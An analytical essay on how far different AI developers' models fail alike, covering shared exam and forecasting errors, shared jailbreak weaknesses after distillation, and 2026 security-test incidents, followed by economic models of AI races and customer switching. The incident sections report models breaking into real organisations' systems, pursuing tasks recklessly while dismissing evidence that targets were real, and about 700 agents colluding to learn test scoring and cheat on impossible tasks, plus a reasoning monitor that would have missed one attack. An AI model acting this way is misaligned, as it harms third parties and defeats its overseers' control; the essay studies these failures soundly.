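Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, at least on exams and forecasts, where researchers have measured this. Researchers still disagree about how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much from questions that are hard for everyone. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, a kind of shared failure that exams would not have revealed. All four companies had such a case at the same outside testing firm.

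### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four choices each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 openly available models and up to ten choices per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

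Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the neural network, added 8 points on the second. Accuracy made a bigger difference on the first leaderboard. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%.

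Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure also adjusts for accuracy, but it uses the probability a model gives each possible answer instead of only its final choice. Kim and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

If that trend is real, the leading developers' models will become more alike as they improve, which would make market selection less effective. But the trend may be partly an artifact of errors in benchmark answer keys. When the key is wrong, the best models will tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions would make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

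Shared errors also make mistakes harder to notice. Developers often use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that graders overrate models less accurate than themselves. A grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, and the problem is worse when both models come from the same company. In a simulation of hiring, 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were no doubt weak rather than wrongly rejected. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, applying to other employers helps much less than it would if the rankings were unrelated.

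### Shared errors in forecasting

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasts instead of exam answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors.

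Because the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three got right with high confidence. The average correlation remained almost unchanged at 0.78.

Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". That conclusion is too strong, because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions and this way of measuring errors produces high correlations even between independent forecasters. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening, and independently name probabilities scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high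 whenever it doesn't. So models that reason quite differently could have an error correlation of 0.77 on events that are hard to predict.

Some of the similarity looks real. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The events were also more predictable than the models' forecasts suggest, since the Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model. However, the community could follow the news, while the models had only a short description of each question.

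In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) set up small betting markets in which all the traders were AI models. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy working alone. Adding more copies, up to 40, did not help.

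That figure is about copies of one model, so it applies best to products that share a base model. Begin and colleagues provide a better guide to rival developers by comparing four small models from different developers: Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. At 0.40, five developers would count as about 1.9 independent ones. Even this estimate may be too pessimistic, because the questions were about popular misconceptions, which would have appeared in all the models' training data.

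### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the results of all such measurements depend on choices the researchers make. "Monoculture" here means that models agree more than expected, so researchers have to decide how much agreement to expect. Nikhil Garg also co-authored Kim and colleagues' study.

A common baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If one model is right with probability *p*₁ and the other with probability *p*₂, and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

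*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The baseline treats every question as equally hard. Suppose two models each get 95% of the questions right on the easy half of a test and 35% right on the hard half. Each model's overall accuracy is 65%, so the baseline predicts that they will agree on 54.5% of questions. But even if their errors on any given question are independent, they will agree on 72.5%. Across the whole test, their errors will have a correlation of 0.40, the same as Begin and colleagues found between different models.

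Jo and colleagues re-analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each possible answer. This baseline accounts for both hard questions and wrong answers that models in general tend to choose. The apparent correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That does not prove the models are independent, because the only way to estimate a question's difficulty is from the models' own answers. Shared errors are hardest to detect when every model in the sample makes them, since the questions they get wrong just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated, even though the models probably have a lot in common. The similarity appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models, which disagreed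 with OpenAI's on some of those questions.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance, use a varied set of models and questions, try several baselines, and investigate any conflicting results. On the first leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to reveal anything. On the second, the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at, and they concluded that at least some of the similarity there was real.

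The raw correlation between failures matters for market selection, whatever its cause. If a situation is so hard that every company's model fails in it, the companies suffer together even if their models share no flaw. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because encouraging developers to use different methods would help much more if their models share a flaw than if the problem is too hard for all of them.

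Models differ much more in what they do when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to get right and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a question. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The different settings may explain part of the gap. Still, declining to answer instead of guessing is closer to a safety practice than exam accuracy is, and models vary enough in how often they do it for the market to select among them.

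### What could make models alike

The simplest cause of shared failures is a common base model, but that explains similarities among systems built by one developer's customers better than similarities among frontier developers' systems, since those developers train their own models. But outsiders cannot always tell which companies share a base model. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the start-up Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

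Overlapping data is another likely cause, because all the large developers train on much of the public internet. Spiro suggests this as a reason for the correlated forecasts but did not test it. The models' forecasts were most biased on the same topics where people's forecasts had been most biased before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. This hints that shared data played a role, but it is based on only five topics.

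*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically how shared training data can make models fail on the same cases. If some kind of case makes up a fraction *p* of all cases, the chance that *N* training examples include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a case that occurs once in 10,000, a dataset of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing it, and one of 30,000 has a 5% chance. Every model trained on a dataset that misses the case may fail on it, however accurate the model is otherwise, and retraining on the same data does not help. Retraining can help only when the failure came from chance in the training process, such as a model's random starting point.

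Begin and colleagues tested preference training more directly by comparing versions of the same model from before and after it. In preference training, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people, or another model, prefer. In Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, the correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike. The experiment did not compare different companies' models, so it does not show that preference training makes those more alike.

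Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues tested whether distillation spreads weaknesses. They estimated how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. If the models share many weaknesses, a few attacks are enough. They then trained all the models in each group on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and afterwards on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

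| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After Claude's outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 attacks | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 attacks | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The extra training may have caused some of the decline by weakening each model separately. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because in a third group, of ten smaller models, individual resistance fell by about 5% while the group's resistance fell by 15%. All these models were small enough for academics to retrain, and frontier developers' best models may have less in common.

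### One testing company, four developers

Developers can also fail together because they use the same supplier. Before releasing a model, they often hire an outside firm to test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. The model tries to break into a simulated company, with its safeguards turned off so that the test measures its full ability. The start-up Irregular runs such tests for several leading developers. Some of its tests mistakenly gave models access to the real internet, and in a few runs the models broke into real organisations' systems.

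Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident at Irregular. Meta announced its own incident the next day and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, CTV News reported. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to Willison (2026).

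Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the target company without noticing that it matched a real website, and several customers' models mistook that website for the target. In Anthropic's account, however, its first three incidents happened in three different scenarios, and a matching name played a part in only one of them. The common factor was the open internet connection.

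The fault was easy to miss. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. But Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures". One advantage of a shared supplier is that repairing a fault protects all its customers at once.

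A shared test could produce the same pattern across the four companies' models even if they behaved independently, so these cases don't establish that the models are alike. If each run with the fault had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a break-in, and each developer's models went through 50,000 such runs, each developer would have a 92% chance of at least one break-in. The chance that all four had one would be 71%.

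The timing of the announcements is also misleading, because the incidents themselves were further apart. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January, and Google's from May. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had announced a separate break-in on 21 July, which helps explain why so many disclosures came within a few weeks.

### Two incidents with other causes

Irregular was not involved in the break-in that OpenAI announced on 21 July. During one of OpenAI's own security tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an agent found its own way online in this case, whereas Irregular's mistake had given other models internet access.

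Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Several mistakes in the test contributed. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, which led many agents to look for ways to cheat, and the system they used to install software let them notice one another. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them. The investigators relied heavily on AI assistants to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warn that these assistants were often unreliable.

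Only OpenAI's agents took part, so the failure was not shared between companies. But the agents' failures were correlated because the agents influenced one another. An agent that would have given up alone could join a plan that others had started. Exams don't detect this kind of correlation because they test each model by itself. Copies of a model that can communicate may therefore fail together much more often than we would predict from their separate errors.

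In another case, models from two companies took the same test. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI said it was not aware of any real-world harm. OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of the 19, which leaves 17 for Anthropic's. This does not prove that Anthropic's model was more prone to such behaviour, because the two models may have been run a different number of times. The actions were also not entirely independent, because OpenAI's model used something that Anthropic's agent had left publicly accessible.

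AISI had switched on internet access deliberately and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. But it had not told the agents how they could use the internet. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

### Shared tests or shared behaviour?

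Mistakes in the tests explain how most of the models reached outside systems, but not why they attacked those systems. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the instructions had told its models that they had no internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

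Anthropic's models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

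Anthropic searched its training for a cause and did not find a single one. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the company doubts that its training directly rewards such reasoning. More alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

Several of the incidents began when a model could not complete its task in the intended way. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, AISI's had no apparent solution, and in at least two of Anthropic's incidents the model could not reach its simulated target. Developers all want models that keep trying at difficult tasks, because customers find such models more useful. Training for persistence could therefore be a common cause, but testing this would require comparing how different companies train their models.

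Irregular doubts that its incident reveals much about any particular model. The real website lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily have broken into it. The missing protections explain why models from several companies were able to break in, but they don't explain why the models attempted it.

The best-supported common cause is the shared test, which explains why four competitors had the same kind of accident. In the other two cases, OpenAI and AISI each made their own mistakes. The models' behaviour contributed in every case. Models from at least two companies tended to press on regardless, and similar training may have produced this tendency, but that is only a guess.

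### From wrong answers to catastrophes

We cannot infer from these measurements how likely several companies' systems are to cause catastrophes at the same time. Two models will give the same wrong answer if they have the same weakness. For two companies to have a disaster at once, something would also have to trigger that weakness in both systems before anyone could respond, and both companies' safeguards would have to fail.

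Different companies' safeguards may fail more independently than their models do. If two companies' models have the same dangerous weakness but their safeguards fail independently, an attack that gets past one company's safeguard may still fail at the other. That protection disappears if both companies use the same safeguard.

A safeguard can also make the same mistake as the model it monitors. Anthropic tested whether some of its new monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. They would have missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Other safeguards, including those on Anthropic's released models, would have blocked the attack.

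Judging by everyday errors could also make shared catastrophes seem less likely than they are. Developers can find and fix frequent mistakes, each in its own way. A very rare danger may be missing from everyone's training data and tests, so all their models could fail on it even if their ordinary errors had little in common. A list of the data, safeguards and testing firms that developers share might therefore be a better guide to such failures than a comparison of their models' exam answers.

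## Do AI companies lose ground when they make safety mistakes?

AI companies' customers can change suppliers easily, so a developer that lost their trust could shrink within a year or two. But so far, customers seem to switch mainly for better models and lower prices. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by late August it was growing faster than Anthropic in a large sample of American businesses. Competition can also make developers less careful before any accident happens, and economists have modelled how this might occur.

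### The race before any accident

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI, once built, will cause a catastrophe, but it also delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

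When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if AGI arrives. They do so because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete for the prize.

The number of firms can determine whether each one expects to gain or lose. As a simplified example, suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and there is a 30% chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. Each of two equal firms has a 35% chance of winning safely, so it expects to gain 35 − 30 = 5. With five equal firms, each has only a 14% chance of winning safely and expects to lose 16. A firm that quit would do even worse, with an expected loss of 30, if the others carried on and the risk stayed the same.

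Market selection cannot help when a catastrophe hurts careful and careless firms equally. A firm that spends more on safety lowers its own chance of winning, while everyone shares the benefit. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is extreme, but both countries are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

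In the model, a company that can convincingly commit to going more slowly may lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The model also implies that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer if there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI companies may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to skimp on safety.

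### Are two rivals safer than ten?

A year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), one of the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but if the loosest version crosses an unknown threshold, every firm suffers a catastrophe. A firm that is stricter than the loosest one therefore hurts its own chances of winning without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the firm that most wants to win.

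Let *N* be the number of firms and π the value of winning to that firm, divided by what a catastrophe would cost it. Let α measure how far a small advantage decides who wins. At best, Polborn's firms stop loosening at the point where a further 1% would reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by this percentage:

α(*N* − 1)π / [*N*(*N* + π)]

A higher figure means more reckless firms, because they accept a larger increase in danger for the same advantage. The table shows the figure for α = 1.

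| Value of winning relative to the cost of catastrophe | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Polborn concludes that competition is most dangerous with two rivals, because with more of them a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. But the table shows that three rivals are more reckless than two if the firm keenest to win would gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. That could well be true of a company that considers only its finances, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose. If its managers count their own deaths and everyone else's as losses, the ratio of gain to loss is probably far below one.

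A larger α makes firms more reckless, however many there are. If even a slight lead decides the contest, they become completely reckless, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe. Complete recklessness is always a possible outcome, because no firm gains by being the only careful one.

So economic theory does not settle whether ten AI developers would be more dangerous than two, but in both models competition makes firms less careful than a single developer would be.

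### Why it is hard to stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tries to explain why such an agreement is so hard.

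In one model, two firms can each stop development for good at any time. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm pushes forward. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have already built. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop eventually, though usually later than a monopolist would. If they learn of it after a long enough delay, they may race forever, which makes the disaster certain. A firm that stops first loses business to its rival until the rival also stops, and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates.

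In the model, if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop racing, the only possible outcome is that both race until disaster. Detecting a stop faster usually helps, but it can backfire when the firms trust each other moderately, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. The model leaves out accidents that hurt only one firm, so market selection cannot work in it.

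### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of people in a race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

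The researchers found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, though they had expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The remaining results are more tentative because they come from a later search of the data for other patterns. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of doing the same were nearly twice as high.

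The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that they become reckless when they fall behind, which is the effect in the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but this was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

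Winners tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe moves a player faster. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, as successful practices do under market selection. With fairly strong selection, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then respond. Selection favoured caution only when Unsafe was very risky for the player who chose it. However, the people in the experiment behaved more like a simulation with weak selection and a lot of random variation.

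### Which market incentives for safety still work?

In most industries, competition does not lead to a race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the usual reasons. Customers who can judge a product's safety avoid dangerous products or pay less for them. Accidents damage a company's reputation, and lawsuits and regulation add to the cost. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain a lot from being first to market, but they don't normally skip safety tests, most plausibly because these pressures make failures expensive.

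Askell and her colleagues thought the same pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, and even its developer may not know how dangerous it is. Many of the people harmed would not be customers. Regulators would find the technology hard to understand, and companies could move abroad.

Customers who care about safety have more information than they did in 2019. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Developers disclosed their break-ins in 2026, and outside firms now publish comparisons of how often models guess when they lack the answer.

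Information about the worst dangers may have become less reliable, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In February 2026, most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

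Askell and colleagues also mention that the people who run, fund and work for AI companies care about how their products affect others, which gives them a reason for caution apart from profit. This may matter a great deal in practice. But if caution is costly, companies whose staff care more will tend to lose ground, unless customers or investors care too.

Their race-to-the-bottom argument also depends on being first being an advantage, which they admit may not be the case. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may also have no finish line, so companies would compete to stay ahead rather than to win once. They would still have reason to hurry, especially if they were close together.

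### What customers reward

The best evidence on customers comes from payments on American bank cards. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four, including 2.4% who paid OpenAI and 0.5% who paid Anthropic. Depending on the company, between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still subscribed a year later. Switching rose around major model releases.

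The researchers also estimated a model of what customers want and found that they are very sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI service than about which one. Paying for several services at once has become less common as each service has added more of the others' capabilities.

CBS News cites an analysis by the bank PNC which found that subscriptions last seven months on average, and describes this as a long time. That figure is close to the bottom of the range implied by annual retention of 20% to 45%. If customers leave at a steady rate, 20% retention means an average subscription of about seven and a half months, and 45% means about 15 months. PNC's figure would understate loyalty if it counted subscriptions that were still running, because those will end up longer.

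Customers who leave this often could punish a careless developer quickly. Suppose a company keeps 30% of its subscribers each year and gains just enough new ones to stay the same size. If an accident reduced its new sign-ups by a quarter, the company would be 17.5% smaller after a year, even if no existing subscriber left because of it. In an industry with loyal customers, a careless firm would shrink much more slowly.

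It is unclear whether customers use this power to reward safety. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card records show when someone switched but not why. The main analysis covers the 82 million consumers who used their cards often enough to be included, and leaves out people who use free versions or get AI through their employer. Still, the timing of the switches suggests that new abilities attract customers. This brings the market closer to Polborn's case of a large α, where a small advantage strongly affects who wins and firms become more reckless.

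Customer switching also rewards companies for releasing models early. If customers leave for each new model, a lead lasts only until a rival's next release. Egan and colleagues expect competition to hold prices down unless one company's models become much better than the others', so companies may also have less profit to spend on safety.

Switching AI companies may become harder. Google has begun connecting its Gemini chatbot to users' email, photos and search history (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Business software companies, which build their products into customers' daily work, keep about 91% of their revenue from existing customers each year, though they are not directly comparable to AI companies. If AI companies also build their products into customers' daily work, customers will have more to lose by leaving, even after an accident.

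### When users left over ethics

In one case, users apparently did leave a company because they disapproved of its actions. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports a measurable spike in people deleting OpenAI's app after the company made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store the same month.

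This gives the market argument some support, since it suggests that some people will change suppliers on principle. But the deal was one company's deliberate and well-publicised decision, so users knew whom to blame. Most of them also seem to have stayed. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together still accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude and all other assistants sharing the rest.

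Customers can also punish a company for being careful. If a model refuses a harmless request, the user can try the same request on a competitor's model a minute later. To that user, a refusal is no different from an inability to do the job. This usefully pushes developers to reduce mistaken refusals, but it may also push them to permit some requests they should refuse.

### Before and after the 2026 incidents

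OpenAI had fallen well behind Anthropic before either company disclosed a break-in. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, to $6.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 50%, to $11.6 billion, and the company made a small operating profit, its first. The quarter ended in June and both companies first disclosed break-ins in late July, so the disclosures cannot explain the gap. Wheatley attributes it mainly to the success of Anthropic's coding tool with businesses.

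Ramp, which issues corporate cards, has data for the following weeks from more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology. Anthropic's share rose from 41% in May to almost 44% in July, while OpenAI's rose from 39% to about 40%. OpenAI started growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), published on 24 August.

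The company behind the most widely reported break-in was winning back business customers a month later. The economist Ara Kharazian suggested this was because developers liked OpenAI's latest products and because the price and strict data-storage terms of Anthropic's Fable model had put customers off. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days. Stored data can help a developer investigate misuse, so these terms may be a precaution that lost Anthropic business.

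Customers may still care about safety. Both companies had disclosed break-ins within ten days of each other, so a customer worried about one company had little reason to switch to the other. OpenAI also released new models that summer and told investors that its growth had accelerated since. It might have grown even faster without the break-in.

Any penalty for an accident would be hard to see in a market that changes this fast. In the second quarter, Anthropic grew at least 27% relative to OpenAI. It would have had to lose more than a fifth of its business to an accident to cancel that gain, and a loss of 3% or 4% would have been indistinguishable from the effects of new models and prices.

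The Ramp shares have limits too. About 56% of the organisations paid for any AI service in July. If the two companies' shares, 44% and 40%, refer to all the organisations in the sample, at least 28% must have paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, because the shares add up to 84%. A business that pays both can move most of its work from one to the other without changing either company's share. The data also leave out many large corporations that use other payment systems.

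Investors' reactions are even harder to measure. Economists could estimate what a crash cost an airline because its shares traded every day, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange in August 2026. Meta is listed, as is Google's parent company, Alphabet, but both make most of their money from advertising, so a fall in their share prices after an AI accident would be a poor measure of the cost of careless AI development.

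### Why safety failures are hard to pin on one company

A customer can easily tell which of two models is better at a common task. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%, about 200 tries with each model give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A business might run that many in a day.

Now suppose one model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks and the other twice. Telling them apart by the same standard would take about 235,000 tries with each. No ordinary customer will run that many, and one who waits for accidents may see none from either model for years. Even Anthropic's first three incidents in 141,006 test runs, if independent, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

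Safety failures are also harder to trace. A customer knows which model failed to fix their software, but someone defrauded by a message that a criminal wrote with a model probably never learns which model it was. Even when the model is known, people may disagree about whether the developer, the customer or a testing company was at fault, as they did about the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

If customers cannot tell which developers are careless, an accident may make them wary of AI in general. Suppose four equal developers share a market and an accident drives away 8% of all customers. If customers know which developer was responsible and leave only that one, it loses 32% of its customers. If they blame the whole industry, each developer loses 8%, whether or not it was careful. The careless developer then bears only a quarter of the total loss, and its market share stays the same.

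Because an accident at one AI developer hurts the others, each has a reason to share safety research even with competitors, but also a reason to spend too little on its own safety work.

The card study contains some evidence against this kind of general blame. People care much more about having some AI service than about which one, so those who lose trust in one developer may well switch to another instead of giving up AI. That makes it more valuable to know which developer is responsible for a failure. If customers had reliable comparisons of rare failures, they could shift a lot of business to safer developers while giving up little themselves. Regulators and large buyers are better able than individual customers to pay for such comparisons, because they can pool results from millions of uses.

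### Can a frontier developer go out of business?

A frontier developer can lose its lead. Many people considered OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in 2025, and within about a year Anthropic had much higher revenue. Market selection requires only this kind of shift. But a careless company that shrinks can still build a dangerous model, and one such model may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Such a company may be able to lose money for a long time before it has to close. OpenAI has raised around $180 billion, according to Wheatley, or almost seven years of revenue at its second-quarter rate. It has already spent much of that money, but it could raise more as long as investors expected large profits later. They might invest even after an accident if they thought the company's next model would succeed.

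Other companies also have an interest in OpenAI's survival. It has signed very large contracts for computing power, and Wheatley warns that the share prices of suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle could fall sharply if it failed to pay. Such suppliers might give it more time or lend it money. A government worried about the wider economy, or about losing a technological lead to another country, might also intervene. As with banks, a rescue seems more likely if several developers are in trouble at once.

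Google DeepMind has a different kind of protection, because its parent company can pay for years of losses with money from its other businesses. This support can end, as it did when General Motors eventually gave up on Cruise's robotaxis. But a parent company that believes its future depends on AI has much more reason to continue than a carmaker with an expensive side business.

Even if an AI company is rescued after a safety mistake, new owners could replace its managers, and a government could require stricter safety rules in return for its help. These changes would be learning or regulation rather than market selection, though managers might still be more careful beforehand if they could lose their jobs and shares.

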